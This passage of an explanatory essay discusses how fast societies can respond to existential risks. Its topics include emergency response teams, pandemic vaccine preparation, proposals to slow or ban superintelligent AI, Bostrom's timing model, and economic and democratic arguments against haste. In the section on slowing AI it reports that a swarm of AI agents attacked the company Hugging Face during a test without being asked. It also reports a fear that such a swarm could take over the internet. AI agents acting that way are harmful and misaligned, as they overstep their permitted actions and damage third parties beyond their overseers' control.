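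The winner must still keep its word when it no longer needs the loser, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admitted that making such promises credible is very hard. Their reply is more convincing for slow human work such as diplomacy than for technical research, where waiting for better tools may often be the best plan. An AI could draft a perfect treaty overnight without giving two governments a reason to trust each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggested postponing some problems until AI can help, for instance by agreeing not to send probes to other stars for now. People would still have to negotiate that agreement early.

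### A reserve for emergencies

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and Gavin Leech wanted to prepare for crises that nobody had foreseen. In *Hinges and crises* (2022), they argued that if this century has an unusual influence on the future, most of that influence probably falls in a few years or months, and some of those will feel like crises. Ideas that were politically impossible can then become policy. During Covid-19, for example, Western countries closed their borders completely and made unconditional payments to large parts of their populations. People can use such a moment if they already have a proposal written and experts ready to advise. Kulveit and Leech thought that those most concerned about the long-term future were used to projects lasting years, such as books and new research fields, and had few of the skills needed to act within months, weeks or days.

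In *What we tried*, Kulveit describes Epidemic Forecasting, a project he started early in the pandemic after trying for two weeks, without success, to persuade better-placed people to do the job. The team combined forecasters' judgments with epidemic models and put the results on a public dashboard, where officials could compare the likely effects of weak and strong restrictions. The team soon had more requests than it could handle. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan but turned away the health ministry of another country with more than 100 million people.

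The team also helped a large vaccine manufacturer predict where infections would be common several months later, because trials produce results sooner when more participants are exposed to the virus. This could have saved months, but it made little difference because Covid-19 was common almost everywhere.

By June 2020 the team had the staff and other ingredients for a new dashboard that, by the founders' own estimate, might have warned Western countries of later waves about three months ahead. According to Kulveit and Leech's *How we failed* (2022), it needed between $100,000 and $500,000. A large outside funder agreed to pay, but the team had no organisation that could take the money. Oxford University could not accept it in a way that let the team hire forecasters in time, and the funder could not give it to a charity it had not vetted. Vetting one would have taken too long and cost too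 much for a grant of $100,000. Nobody else stepped in, and the team never built the dashboard.

*Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) proposed forming a team before an emergency occurs. It would be called ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, where "longtermist" means giving great weight to the far future. Paying talented people to wait for a disaster would keep them from other valuable work, so Kulveit and Leech suggested a reserve of 30 to 50 people with ordinary occupations, such as academics, consultants and doctoral students. Each would promise to be more than 90 percent likely to switch to emergency work at two days' notice.

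A dormant institution would support them, with legal bodies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, and with money and managers ready. Somebody would monitor risks around the world and call up the right team when one passed an agreed threshold. The reservists would also meet for one or two weeks every year to work on a war game or a small real problem. Epidemic Forecasting had often been short of project managers who understood research, so ALERT was to have more managers than it needed. The earlier team had worked only because its core members already knew each other, and Kulveit and Leech thought it would have done much better if they had trained together before the pandemic.

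By October 2022, ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but it got little further. Leech wrote in June 2024 that it had only ever been five people and a list of contacts, and that the main obstacle was finding a director and funding at the same time, when each depended on the other. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also promised a grant but never paid it. Reserves are hard to fund in any case, because they have little to show donors in a quiet year.

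An organisation with regular work avoids that problem. In reply to the ALERT proposal, Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities pointed out that his group had moved five researchers to full-time Covid-19 work in March 2020. It later cut back to one researcher because it found no workable opportunities better than its normal work.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, revived ALERT in a cheaper and more casual form as Sentinel. According to Sempere's *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, he and a colleague had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets but lacked the means to help enough people leave.

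The handover showed how easy it is to lose a reserve. ALERT's founders asked their potential reservists to sign up again with Sentinel, and a large majority never did. Sempere had to build a new emergency team, which had nine members when he wrote. He convened part of it during and after Iranian strikes on Israel. The forecasters had anticipated the strikes a week before and again the day before, but the team took no action beyond learning to assemble faster.

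Sentinel's forecasting side has been more productive. According to its newsletter, its software scans millions of news items a week, language models make a first selection, and forecasters estimate the chances of the most worrying developments. A typical issue, *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026), included the question of whether the United States would strike Iran before April. Sentinel therefore has a working method for detecting dangers, but its capacity to respond to them is still largely untested.

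### Vaccines within 100 days

Governments, companies and charities are attempting something similar on a far larger scale through the 100 Days Mission, which began in 2021. Its goal, as set out in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), is to have safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for mass production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

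Nobody could complete an ordinary vaccine programme in that time, so preparation means finishing as much as possible while the disease is still unknown. Scientists develop **vaccine platforms**, such as mRNA, that they can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. They study whole families of viruses and take some candidate drugs and vaccines through early testing. Regulators work out in advance how they will judge a new product. Laboratories, factories and trial sites stay ready to start.

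The mission was still well short of its goal in January 2026, when its secretariat judged in the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen again, most steeply for treatments, and the United States had closed its antiviral drug discovery centres and Project NextGen, a vaccine and treatment programme. The secretariat also warned that the systems for activating a rapid response were insufficiently tested. Its mandate ends in March 2027, and it still needed to find someone to take over monitoring progress.

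A test came within months, when an outbreak of Bundibugyo ebolavirus began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus is related to Zaire ebolavirus, which caused the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Lurie and Kelland (2026) compared the two responses in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, written for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. In West Africa, 138 days passed between the first reports to the World Health Organization and the declaration of an international emergency, compared with 12 days this time. CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case.

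Some of that gain probably came from experience with Ebola and Covid-19 rather than from the mission. Still, it shows that preparation can take months off a response. But giving a first dose in a safety trial on day 80 falls far short of having a vaccine ready for mass production on day 100. By 13 September, about four months after the first reports, there were more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, and still no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). In late August, CEPI had taken on a fifth candidate, which had yet to enter human trials. Its developers were adapting a platform similar to one used for an existing smallpox and mpox vaccine, as CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) explains.

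Preparation for other diseases continued during the outbreak. In September, Indonesia and CEPI brought more than 120 experts together in Jakarta to rehearse a response to "Disease X", a hypothetical new illness (CEPI, *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia's outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise*, 2026). Later that month, CEPI announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom towards its plan for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026).

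### Preparing for the wrong emergency

The world had prepared for the wrong species of Ebola virus. Vaccines were licensed against Zaire ebolavirus but not against Bundibugyo, which had caused only small outbreaks and offered manufacturers almost no market. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, refers to this gap in the title of *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026). New Zealand's planners had made a comparable mistake before Covid-19, when they prepared for influenza.

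In both cases people had at least prepared for a similar disease. They may not manage even that for technologies that nobody has invented yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse conceded that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the compressed decade they imagined would have had no idea of many of its main challenges.

Even a general reserve depends on assumptions about the emergency. Kulveit and Leech expected the lessons of Covid-19 to carry over to crises that last weeks or years, are at least partly visible, and involve governments and the public. They expected those lessons to be much less useful if an AI got out of control within hours.

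General capacity also has a disadvantage that Ord's essay does not discuss. Take the response that would come 6 months too late, and suppose a general reserve saves 4 months whatever the danger is. A detailed plan for one danger saves 12 months if it fits the danger that comes, but the chance of that is only 1 in 5. The reserve saves more on average, 4 months compared with 2.4, but the response still comes 2 months late every time. The detailed plan prevents the disaster one time in five.

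The average time saved can therefore mislead when the harm can't be prevented after a particular date. If the response would otherwise be only 3 months late, the reserve is enough every time, while the detailed plan still fails four times in five. The right choice depends on how late the response would be without preparation, which people have to guess before they have seen the danger.

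## The case for slowing the technology

Slowing a technology can also help a response come in time, by delaying the danger. In the invented example, the harm became unpreventable after 24 months and the response took 30. If the technology had developed at three-quarters of its pace from the start, the 24 months would have become 32, and the same institutions would have finished two months early. Nobody would have had to guess which danger to prepare for, because extra time helps with any of them.

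Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that since about that summer, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a slowdown that also binds its rivals, though that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

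### Ways to buy time

The most drastic proposal is to ban the dangerous technology altogether. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called for this in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A ban gives institutions more time for as long as it lasts. It also avoids one half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty and expense of controlling an entrenched technology, because no business or public service yet depends on superintelligence.

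It is hard to define what the ban covers. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress on 23 September that defines superintelligence in two ways. It is either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A developer might not know that a system met either definition until after training it.

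The same bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Development of these systems therefore couldn't continue before the department was ready to regulate them, however long that took.

Other systems could, though. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. At that rate, a system that needs ten times the bill's threshold today would fall below it in about two years. Algorithms and hardware would also keep improving during a pause that stopped only large training runs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, which makes the combined gain 4.5-fold. After a two-year pause, the first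 large run could therefore be effectively 20 times as large for the same money. Such a sudden jump might leave institutions worse off than steady progress would have.

Safety rules can slow a technology even if nobody intends them to. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested requiring companies to test models for alignment and dangerous abilities before release. People who oppose a pause might still support such tests on their merits. But while a company waits for permission to release a model, it can use the model in its own research, where METR found AI speeding up progress. A *Statement* (2026) by Anthony Aguirre therefore calls for requiring companies to get a licence before development as well as before release, and for a halt to AI systems improving themselves. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme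 technological risks.

A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down without anyone else's consent. If it has a six-month lead, it can spend six months on extra precautions before a rival catches up. That would exactly cancel the shortfall in the invented example. But the leader has to go fast to build that lead, and its rivals may speed up in response. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought rivals might agree to let a leader keep its lead if it credibly promised to share power and benefits later.

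In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also proposed starting the intelligence explosion earlier so that its peak would be lower. Suppose AI software can become 1,000 times more efficient before it reaches its limits. If people achieve a tenfold gain before AI takes over the research, a hundredfold gain is left for the fast period, but if they achieve a hundredfold gain first, only a tenfold gain is left and the explosion ends sooner. The drawback is that the dangers would also arrive earlier, while institutions are still unprepared. This option may no longer be available, since METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the fast period may already be starting.

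### When waiting is worth the risk

Whether delay makes humanity safer depends on two kinds of risk. A **state risk** grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Each year that countries keep large nuclear arsenals, for example, brings some chance of a catastrophic war. A **transition risk** comes from going through a change, such as creating the first superintelligence, however long the change takes. Delay adds to state risk but may lower transition risk if people use the time well.

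Suppose the state risk is 0.2 percent a year, about a hundred times the ceiling that Beckstead and Ord put on natural risks. Over ten years it comes to

1 − 0.998^10 ≈ 2 percent

A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the transition risk by at least about 2 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to roughly 8 percent.

This assumes that a successful transition would end the state risk, for instance because superintelligence helped prevent wars and pandemics. If the state risk would continue regardless, the delay would add no risk. But the waiting period might be unusually dangerous, because people could misuse existing AI. At a state risk of 1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would add 9.6 percentage points of risk, so it would barely reduce the total even if it removed the whole 10 percent transition risk.

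### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk opened this subject, has since considered when to develop superintelligence if one counts only people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 620 million would die during a ten-year delay. Bostrom expected superintelligence to prevent many of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

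In his simplest model, the only choice is whether to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch goes well, people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). The limit is this high largely because the gain in years is so large. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

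Bostrom then allowed for delay, during which safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105. By this reckoning, people should launch superintelligence once its chance of killing everyone has fallen to 18.6 percent, because waiting longer would do people now alive more harm than good.

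The same formula leads to a very different conclusion for someone who cares only whether humanity survives. For that person, the yearly risk of waiting is the 0.2 percent chance of extinction instead of a 2.5 percent chance of dying, and *m*₁ is zero. With these values, it is best to delay the launch until its risk falls to 1.9 percent.

| Risk if launched now | Best delay, counting only people now alive | Best delay, counting only humanity's survival |
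|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | 9 years |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 23 years |
| 50 percent | 9 years | 31 years |

The middle column comes from Bostrom's results, and the last column applies his formula to the invented state risk. Both use the same assumptions about the technology and progress in safety, so the whole difference between them comes from whose interests count and what those people lose by waiting.

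Within Bostrom's own framework, the best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. With a 50 percent initial risk, he found that people should launch at once if safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk a year, and wait 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent. Discounting the future lengthens some delays, because centuries of extra life then count for less. With a 3 percent yearly discount, a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

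The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expected safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, then 25 percent a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves the risk. He summarized his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly thought that calls to pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but he thought researchers could learn a great deal from today's models.

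The main objection is that Bostrom's starting point determines his conclusion. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that existing people do care about humanity's future. The critic thought almost any politician would be appalled at the prospect of everyone becoming infertile, even if everyone alive today stayed happy until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on future generations than on the present one, and that philosophers often explore the consequences of a view without endorsing it. He had also warned that the paper left out important considerations and did not by itself support any policy.

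That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the critic is right about using it as a guide. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still regard extinction as far worse than eight billion separate deaths. The surgery comparison misses this, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind. Anyone who gives real weight to both columns of the table will want a delay between the two values.

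### Getting rivals to slow down together

Anyone who slows down alone is at a disadvantage, so most of these proposals need cooperation. In September 2026 they received unusually prominent support at the United Nations. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing AI safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), the leaders wanted binding safety measures. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", as Aguirre recounts, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards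 for testing models.

The declaration shows that many governments want a slower or safer race, but a slowdown that leaves out the United States or China would mostly hand the lead to whichever kept going. Each might prefer that both slow down, yet each does better by racing if it expects the other to cheat. Amodei proposed starting with companies in democratic countries and then approaching authoritarian governments, and he acknowledged that compliance would be hard to check. Bostrom suggested a narrower pause, in which both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period when their projects are level and about to build dangerous systems. Inspectors might confirm that the biggest data centres were idle, which should be easier than establishing what a working data centre is computing, although it would not reveal a secret one.

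Bostrom also listed ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous countries, or from civilian companies to armies if the rules exempted national security. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A worldwide ban might become permanent, because no country would be left to show what the technology could do.

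Competition law may stop companies from agreeing to slow down, even within one country. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic and the other three companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers argue that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly is illegal and makes subscriptions less valuable.

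The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies may slow down only on their own, which their own staff believe competition prevents. Public expressions of support are weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit could still make companies wary of discussing safety with each other.

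Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing that the government need not join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for an exemption, but they would be asking a government whose president, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

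### Agreeing on a slowdown in time

A slowdown is itself a countermeasure, so it has a response lag too. The table shows the latest month in which a slowdown could begin and still leave enough time for the 30-month response discussed earlier, assuming the technology runs at full pace until the slowdown takes effect.

| Pace after the slowdown begins | If 24 months were available | If 12 months were available |
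|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 18 | Too late from the start |
| One quarter | Month 22 | Month 6 |
| Complete halt | Just before month 24, for 6 months | Just before month 12, for 18 months |

The longer people take to agree, the more drastic the slowdown has to be, and drastic measures are harder to agree on. With the faster technology, even halving the pace immediately would not be enough.

Formal agreement looked distant in September 2026. In Britain, more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). New treaties can take years to negotiate, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take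 over the entire internet. Such a takeover would not be an existential catastrophe, but his fear suggests how little time he thought there was.

Companies can take some steps much faster. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Some companies have also paused training or withheld models on their own. A leading company can use up its lead by slowing down without negotiating, but Bostrom judged that whichever company was ahead led by only a few months.

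Bostrom's preferred pause would come when it is hardest to arrange. The most productive period of safety work in his scenario lasts three and a half months, and a government that began deliberating only when that period started would miss it. The developer would have to stop voluntarily, or governments would have to agree beforehand on what would make everyone stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested the point at which AI does half the labour of machine learning research as a possible marker for the start of an intelligence explosion. Stopping there would require a company to give up its advantage just as it became most valuable. People who doubt that any company would do so have a strong reason to prefer Miotti's ban, even though it would come earlier than Bostrom thinks best.

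## The case against haste

People who want faster institutions, earlier preparation or slower technology all fear being late more than being wrong. Critics of urgency are more afraid of being wrong. They point out that a government in a hurry may guard against a danger that doesn't exist, or take powers that it never gives back. Some also doubt that slowness is the reason governments fail to act.

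### Deciding before the facts are in

Quick procedures cannot replace missing information. Sandberg warned against acting on old data, but also against deciding with too little data. He argued that however fast computers are, the speed of a decision may be limited by how much uncertainty people will accept. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. Automated traders compete on speed, so checking the news would have taken too long. A trader can reverse such a mistake within minutes, but a government that has shut down an industry over a false alarm will find it much harder.

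A hasty decision-maker gives up what economists call **option value**, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for the development of wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry 1974) applied the idea to a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restated the simplest version, in which a planner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or build on it. Building is permanent, and the planner learns at the start of the second period which use is better.

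Suppose that next year building will turn out to be worth either 10 more than preservation or 8 less, with equal chances. On average it comes out ahead by 1. A planner who looks only at the average will therefore build now for any immediate profit, however small. A planner who waits will build only if the news is good, and can expect half of 10, which is 5. If *B* is the net benefit of building and E means the average over the possible outcomes,

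option value = E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0) = 5 − 1 = 4

Building immediately makes sense only if it earns a profit of more than 4 in the first year. Option value is never negative, because a planner who learns something useless can ignore it. Fisher admitted that generations of analysts, himself included, had used the average anyway.

In the model of wild land, building is the irreversible step, so option value is a reason to delay it. The same reasoning would favour delaying a dangerous technology. Critics of haste apply it to the countermeasure instead, which is fair when the countermeasure is also hard to undo. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost–benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, as when someone buys equipment that has only one use. Fisher also proved that the model of wild land is mathematically equivalent to one that economists use for a company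 deciding whether to make an irreversible investment in a factory. Both sides can therefore appeal to option value, and each has to show that its opponents' mistake would be harder to reverse.

### What a year's wait costs

An invented example shows when waiting is better. A danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. If it strikes, people lose 1,000, but they can prevent it for 20. Acting now costs 20 whether or not the danger is real.

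If they wait a year, they will learn the truth. Nine times in ten there is no danger and they pay nothing. Otherwise they pay 20 if they can still prevent the harm, and lose 1,000 if they can't. Let *q* be the chance that prevention becomes impossible during the year. The expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × [20(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*] = 2 + 98*q*

Waiting is better if *q* is below 18/98, or about 18 percent. If there is no chance of missing the opportunity, the average loss from waiting is only 2, so the option to wait is worth 18.

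If the loss is 100,000 instead, the cost of waiting becomes 2 + 9,998*q*, and the threshold falls to about 0.18 percent. Two people can therefore agree on how likely the danger is and what prevention costs, yet disagree about whether to hurry. One may be thinking of a faulty product that the maker can recall next year, and the other of a disaster that nobody could reverse. In the terms introduced earlier, *q* is the chance that the time margin turns negative while the problem is still being studied.

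The example assumes that a year's research is sure to settle the question. If the chance of that is one in two, and people who are still uncertain after the year take the precaution if they can, the expected loss from waiting is 11 + 89*q*. The threshold for the smaller loss then drops from 18 percent to 10 percent. If the research cannot settle anything, waiting is never better than acting now. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, makes the general point that delay is better only if people expect to have better information when they decide later, or expect the action to become more beneficial.

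Collingridge's dilemma suggests that the price of prevention will rise, but paying more to act is far less harmful than losing the ability to act. If the price rises from 20 to 50 during the year, the threshold falls only from 18 percent to 16 percent.

People may also be able to lower *q* without adopting the full measure. If *q* is 30 percent, waiting costs 31.4 on average, so acting now is better at 20. Suppose that spending 3 on trained inspectors and a draft law would cut *q* to 5 percent. Preparing and waiting would then cost 9.9 on average, less than half as much as acting now. A critic of haste therefore has good reason to support preparation. If the loss is 100,000, however, preparing and waiting would cost about 505 on average even with *q* at 5 percent, compared with 20 for acting at once.

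### What economists add on precaution

The precautionary principle, as the 1992 Rio Declaration stated it, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that option value does not straightforwardly justify this principle, though it might seem to.

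Two imaginary economies consume a possibly toxic substance. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to discover how harmful the substance is. That economy has a reason to carry on for now and cut back later if the news is bad, but it also has a reason to cut back immediately. Because it will adjust its later consumption to whatever scientists find, it takes on more risk in the future. Careful people set something aside against a riskier future, which here means consuming less of the substance today.

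Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. In a standard model of preferences, a single number, γ, measures how much people dislike risking a given share of what they consume. At consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes

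γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1

Oddly, then, the prospect of better science should make a mildly risk-averse society act earlier and a strongly risk-averse one act later. Gollier and Treich concluded in their survey, *Option Value and Precaution*, that the option-value case for precaution has "a weak economic basis" because effects such as this one interfere. But the model describes harm that builds up with use, such as the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate, and a society that lives through the damage and adjusts. It offers little guidance about a single disaster that ends all further choices.

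### When the cure can be as bad as the disease

The argument so far has treated prevention as harmless. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticised existential risk researchers for paying too little attention to "response risk", the chance that a response does more harm than good. The calculation should include this risk. Suppose the measure itself may cause a loss as large as the danger would, whether people take it now or next year.

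| Loss if the danger strikes | Chance that the measure causes an equal loss | Waiting wins if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 18 percent |
| 100,000 | None | 0.18 percent |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 percent |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.3 percent |

The best argument against haste on existential risks is that a measure meant to prevent an enormous loss could also cause one. Almost any delay looks reckless when only the danger could do so. If the measure could too, the size of the loss largely cancels out, and the decision depends on which disaster is more likely. Defenders of this argument still have to explain how a particular measure could do that much damage. Testing an AI model before its release plainly could not, but giving one government permanent control over everyone else might.

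Cremer and Kemp also doubted that people should rely on such calculations when they can only guess at the probabilities. They cited Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The offer is almost certainly a lie, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. By the same reasoning, a large enough imagined loss would justify acting at once on any suspicion, however weak. A government that accepted this would soon run out of money and public patience. Nobody can measure *q* for a new technology either, so the example is more useful for finding out why people disagree than for deciding what a minister should do.

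### Who gains from an emergency

A rushed response can also do political harm. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that it allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them and laid the basis for much of today's surveillance. They argued that governments often use a crisis to reassert their authority and escape scrutiny, a habit they called the "Stomp Reflex". Supposedly temporary measures then become permanent. Governments could use fear of human extinction to justify far more than they did with fear of terrorism.

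Emergency powers may not provide the safety that would justify their drawbacks. Cremer and Kemp cited a study of natural disasters which found that the more emergency provisions an executive used, the more people died, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments that rely heavily on such powers may protect their citizens badly for other reasons, but it still counts against assuming that concentrated power saves lives.

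Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a response to an existential threat. Because a war might begin without warning, the United States gave the president alone the ability to launch its missiles, which means a single rash decision could cause a nuclear catastrophe. Richard Nixon boasted that one phone call from his office could kill 70 million people within 25 minutes. According to Cremer and Kemp, the scholar Elaine Scarry regards this arrangement as a violation of the constitution and calls it a "thermonuclear monarchy".

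Measures prepared early can still be abused. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what it would take to survive an invention that would devastate civilisation by default. His answer included worldwide surveillance, possibly with everyone wearing cameras and microphones. In some scenarios, this surveillance would have to be running before anyone made the invention. Cremer and Kemp replied that aspiring autocrats could use such ideas to undermine democracy. They also noted that the people in armies, large technology companies and powerful states who are most likely to create these dangers often control the surveillance as well.

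The political theorist William Scheuerman thinks the speed of events can weaken democracy even if nobody abuses an emergency. Presidents and ministers can act within hours, while parliaments and courts need time to hear arguments. When events speed up, more decisions fall to the executive because no other branch can make them soon enough. Scheuerman's *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* links this acceleration to the decline of legislatures across the rich democracies in the twentieth century.

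Even constitutional rules, which are meant to last indefinitely, become obsolete sooner when society changes fast. In the United States, formal amendment is notoriously difficult. Scheuerman argued in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* that acceleration therefore favours ways of adapting a constitution that involve less public participation and debate.

The theory is more developed than the evidence for it. In the research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, Kees van Kersbergen notes that work on social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision. Wars and the growth of the state could explain much of the same shift of power towards executives.

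### Deliberating before the emergency

A late response may threaten democracy more than an early one. The Patriot Act followed an attack that the government had failed to prevent, when frightened legislators had little desire to debate. If officials notice a danger sooner and assess it faster, parliament has more time to argue about what to do. The risk of abuse comes mainly from rushing the decision, so it is a weak objection to speeding up the other stages.

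Scarry (2012) argued in *Thinking in an Emergency* that acting quickly does not require giving up thinking. Governments sometimes tell citizens that there is no time to deliberate, but citizens can deliberate beforehand and practise what they decide. One of Scarry's examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which a bystander can start within seconds because other people have already worked out the procedure and taught it. Another is Switzerland's system of fallout shelters. According to a review in The Christian Century, the Swiss have spent 60 years designing it to hold every inhabitant, and ordinary people rehearse the tasks they would carry out. Because people already know what to do, they don't have to give a leader extra power in an emergency.

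This works best for emergencies that people can describe in advance. The Swiss knew what a bomb would do and how thick a wall had to be. Citizens rehearsing a response to a technology nobody has built yet face the same difficulty as the planners who prepared for the wrong species of Ebola virus.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp suggest putting proposals for reducing existential risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect this to restrain leaders and also to improve decisions, because people who think differently catch one another's mistakes. Involving the public need not lead to inaction on risk. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended extensive new policies, and some experts complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

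Cremer and Kemp think researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too readily, and they offer weather modification as a counterexample. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 treaty prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. Their position is therefore compatible with slowing AI, provided the public has a say. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's fear of a dangerous AI swarm within 6 to 12 months, since an assembly needs time to learn about the subject before it can give advice.

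### Whether slow law does some good

Adam Thierer, who writes about technology policy, welcomes some effects of the pacing problem. He argues that because legislatures cannot keep up with technology, governments have to rethink how they regulate, and they increasingly turn to "soft law", such as guidelines and voluntary standards. Larry Downes went further in 2009 and treated the gap between technology and law largely as a benefit. Thierer complains that advocates of early regulation rarely supply a detailed plan, and he expects societies to adapt to new technologies by muddling through, as they have before.

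The case against haste is strongest while a technology is new, because officials know least about it then. If they base a rule on a misunderstanding, the rule may remain long after people recognize the mistake. A slow legislature has more time to learn that a feared harm never appeared.

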